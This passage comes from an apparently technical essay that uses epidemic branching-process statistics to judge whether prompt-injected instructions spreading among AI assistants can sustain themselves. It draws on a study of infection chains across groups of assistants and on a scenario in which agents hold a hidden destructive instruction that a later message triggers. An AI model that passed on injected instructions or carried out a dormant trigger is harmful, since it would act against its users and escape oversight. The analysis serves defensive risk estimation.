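Someone who expects persistence can reply that the defenders' response has to last. Suppose there are 1,000 active members when defenders bring the reproduction number down to 0.8. The chance that any remain after $n$ generations is at most $1{,}000 \times 0.8^n$, so after 45 generations there is at least a 95% chance that all have gone. If the defenders relax after 20 generations, about 12 members remain on average, and the process can grow again. The response also has to reach every group of types that can sustain itself.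 Without an estimate of how long defenders can maintain the response, a spectral radius above 1 supports only the claim that sustained growth is possible from some starting types while hosts are plentiful.

### How the estimate itself goes wrong

Even a careful count of offspring can put the reproduction number on the wrong side of 1. Suppose an outbreak starts with one member, reaches $N$ members in total and ends. Everyone except the founder is somebody's offspring, so the average number of offspring is

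$$\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

If instructions spread from one agent to all 30 in an office, the average number of agents infected per carrier is 29/30, or 0.97, even if the first few carriers each infected three others. Late carriers have almost nobody left to infect, which lowers the average. This average is below 1 for every finished outbreak, so it makes them all look subcritical.

We can estimate the early reproduction rate only from members that were active while most hosts were still uninfected. In the 30-assistant groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the average was at least 1.3 for assistants infected in the first 15 steps. It fell to between 0.41 and 0.94, depending on the model, for those infected in steps 16 to 30.

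Early counts can also be too high if the analyst includes only outbreaks that took off. With Poisson offspring and a reproduction number of 1.5, founders whose lines survive have 2.1 offspring on average. Recording the introductions that failed removes this bias.

Any one outbreak has few early members, so a sample may contain no large spreaders. *Share-Borne AI Virus* bases its estimates on 19 to 30 early infections per model. If the true reproduction number is 1.5 and the dispersion parameter is 0.1, about 35% of samples of 25 members have an average below 1. In other samples, one exceptional spreader accounts for most of the total. Fixing this requires more outbreaks, because following the same outbreak for longer mostly adds late members.

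Tests that end too soon create a different bias. Suppose four chains of infected assistants each reach a fifth assistant, and only one chain has stopped by the time the test ends. The chains have made 16 successful steps and had one failure, so the estimated chance of continuing at each step is 16/17, or 0.94. Counting the end of the test as a failure for the other three chains lowers the estimate to 16/20, or 0.80.

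This happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where 65 of 69 runs ended before the researchers could tell whether the chain had stopped. After correcting for this, they estimate a continuation probability of 0.98. Counting all 69 runs as failures would have given roughly 0.74. With the correction, they estimate that 85% of chains would still be active at the seventh assistant.

The corrected estimates may still be too low. The researchers treated a chain as stopped if it had not deepened for more than three time steps and clean assistants remained, but one line in the larger groups resumed after 23 inactive steps. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* makes a related correction for clusters of infection that might still have been growing when its case counts ended on 17 March.

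### Estimating from complete chains

If a process is known to be subcritical, the sizes of its finished chains are enough to estimate $m$. Suppose $C$ separate introductions lead to $N$ members in total. All but $C$ of them are offspring, so the estimate is

$$\hat m = \frac{N-C}{N} = 1 - \frac{1}{\text{mean chain size}}.$$

A mean chain size of 4 gives a reproduction number of 0.75. The formula gives a value below 1 for any data, for the same reason that every finished outbreak looks subcritical. It can therefore measure how far below the threshold a process is, but can't show that the process is below it. That requires separate evidence, such as many chains ending while plenty of hosts remained, with no unfinished chains left out.

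Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, show that when offspring numbers follow a negative binomial distribution, chain sizes alone give the same best estimate of $m$ as knowing who infected whom. They tested this on monkeypox cases recorded between 1980 and 1984 in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Chain sizes and contact tracing both gave 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.42. However, contact tracing gave a more precise estimate of how unevenly people spread the infection.

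The estimate tends to be slightly too low in small samples. For example, two samples with mean sizes of 2 and 6 give estimates of 0.50 and 0.83, which average 0.67, but the average of the two mean sizes, 4, gives an estimate of 0.75. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith find that this bias is usually too small to be worth correcting.

Errors in recording cases can matter more. If investigators miss individual cases at random, chains look shorter and the estimate is too low. If they notice only a few cases but then trace everyone connected to them, they find most of the large chains and miss many small ones. The estimate is then too high. In simulations, the estimates were fairly reliable when investigators found at least 80% of cases.

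Mistaking introductions for offspring also raises the estimate. The monkeypox data contain 125 clusters, some of which began with more than one person infected by an animal. Treating each cluster as a single chain counts 22 introductions as offspring and, by the formula, raises the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.40. An analyst of AI agents would make the same mistake by assuming that agents with similar instructions had copied them from one another when several had read them on the same web page.

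A single large chain doesn't prove that a process has become supercritical. Using their monkeypox estimates, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith calculate a 95% chance that the largest of 100 chains has fewer than 17 cases. With Poisson offspring and the same mean, that threshold would be 10 cases. An analyst who ignored variation in how many people each case infects could therefore mistake an unremarkable chain of 12 cases for evidence of a new, more infectious type.

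### Evidence for each link and evidence for the chain

Often nobody has measured a full cycle of reproduction, so the argument relies on separate studies of its steps. Matsuoka breaks each entry of the matrix into five factors: how often a carrier makes contact, how long it stays active, and the probabilities that its message arrives, that the message works, and that the effect lasts.

Suppose a carrier makes two contacts a day for five days, and separate studies put each of the three probabilities at 50%. Multiplying gives $10 \times 0.5^3 = 1.25$, which is above the threshold, but this assumes the steps are independent. The same three rates are also consistent with a reproduction number of 5, if the same half of contacts succeed at all three steps, or 0, if no contact succeeds at all three.

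To multiply the rates safely, we have to measure each one among contacts that got through the earlier steps in the same system. Matsuoka proposes measuring the factors separately for each pair of agent classes in a contained test network. Such a study should also count complete transmissions to check the product. In the tool-library experiments, a product of three separately measured factors overestimated growth by up to twelve times.

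Matsuoka's general rule is that evidence for every link in a chain shows that each link is feasible, but not that the whole chain has ever occurred or that the links work equally well in combination. This holds even when several real incidents each cover part of the chain. Matsuoka applies the rule to a scenario in which many agents carry a hidden destructive instruction that a later message activates. Researchers had demonstrated every component, and some components had appeared in real attacks, but Matsuoka found no public record of the complete sequence up to 5 August 2026.

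The rule shows that a process isn't necessarily able to sustain itself just because each of its steps has worked somewhere. It doesn't show that the process can't sustain itself, or even that it is unlikely to be able to. Nor does it weaken the evidence from experiments that observed whole cycles, such as the chains of up to eight assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, although that evidence applies only to the conditions of the experiment.

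Reassuring arguments have to meet the same standard. If five defences each stop 90% of attacks in separate tests, one attack in 100,000 gets past all five if their failures are independent, but one in ten does if the same attacks defeat every defence.
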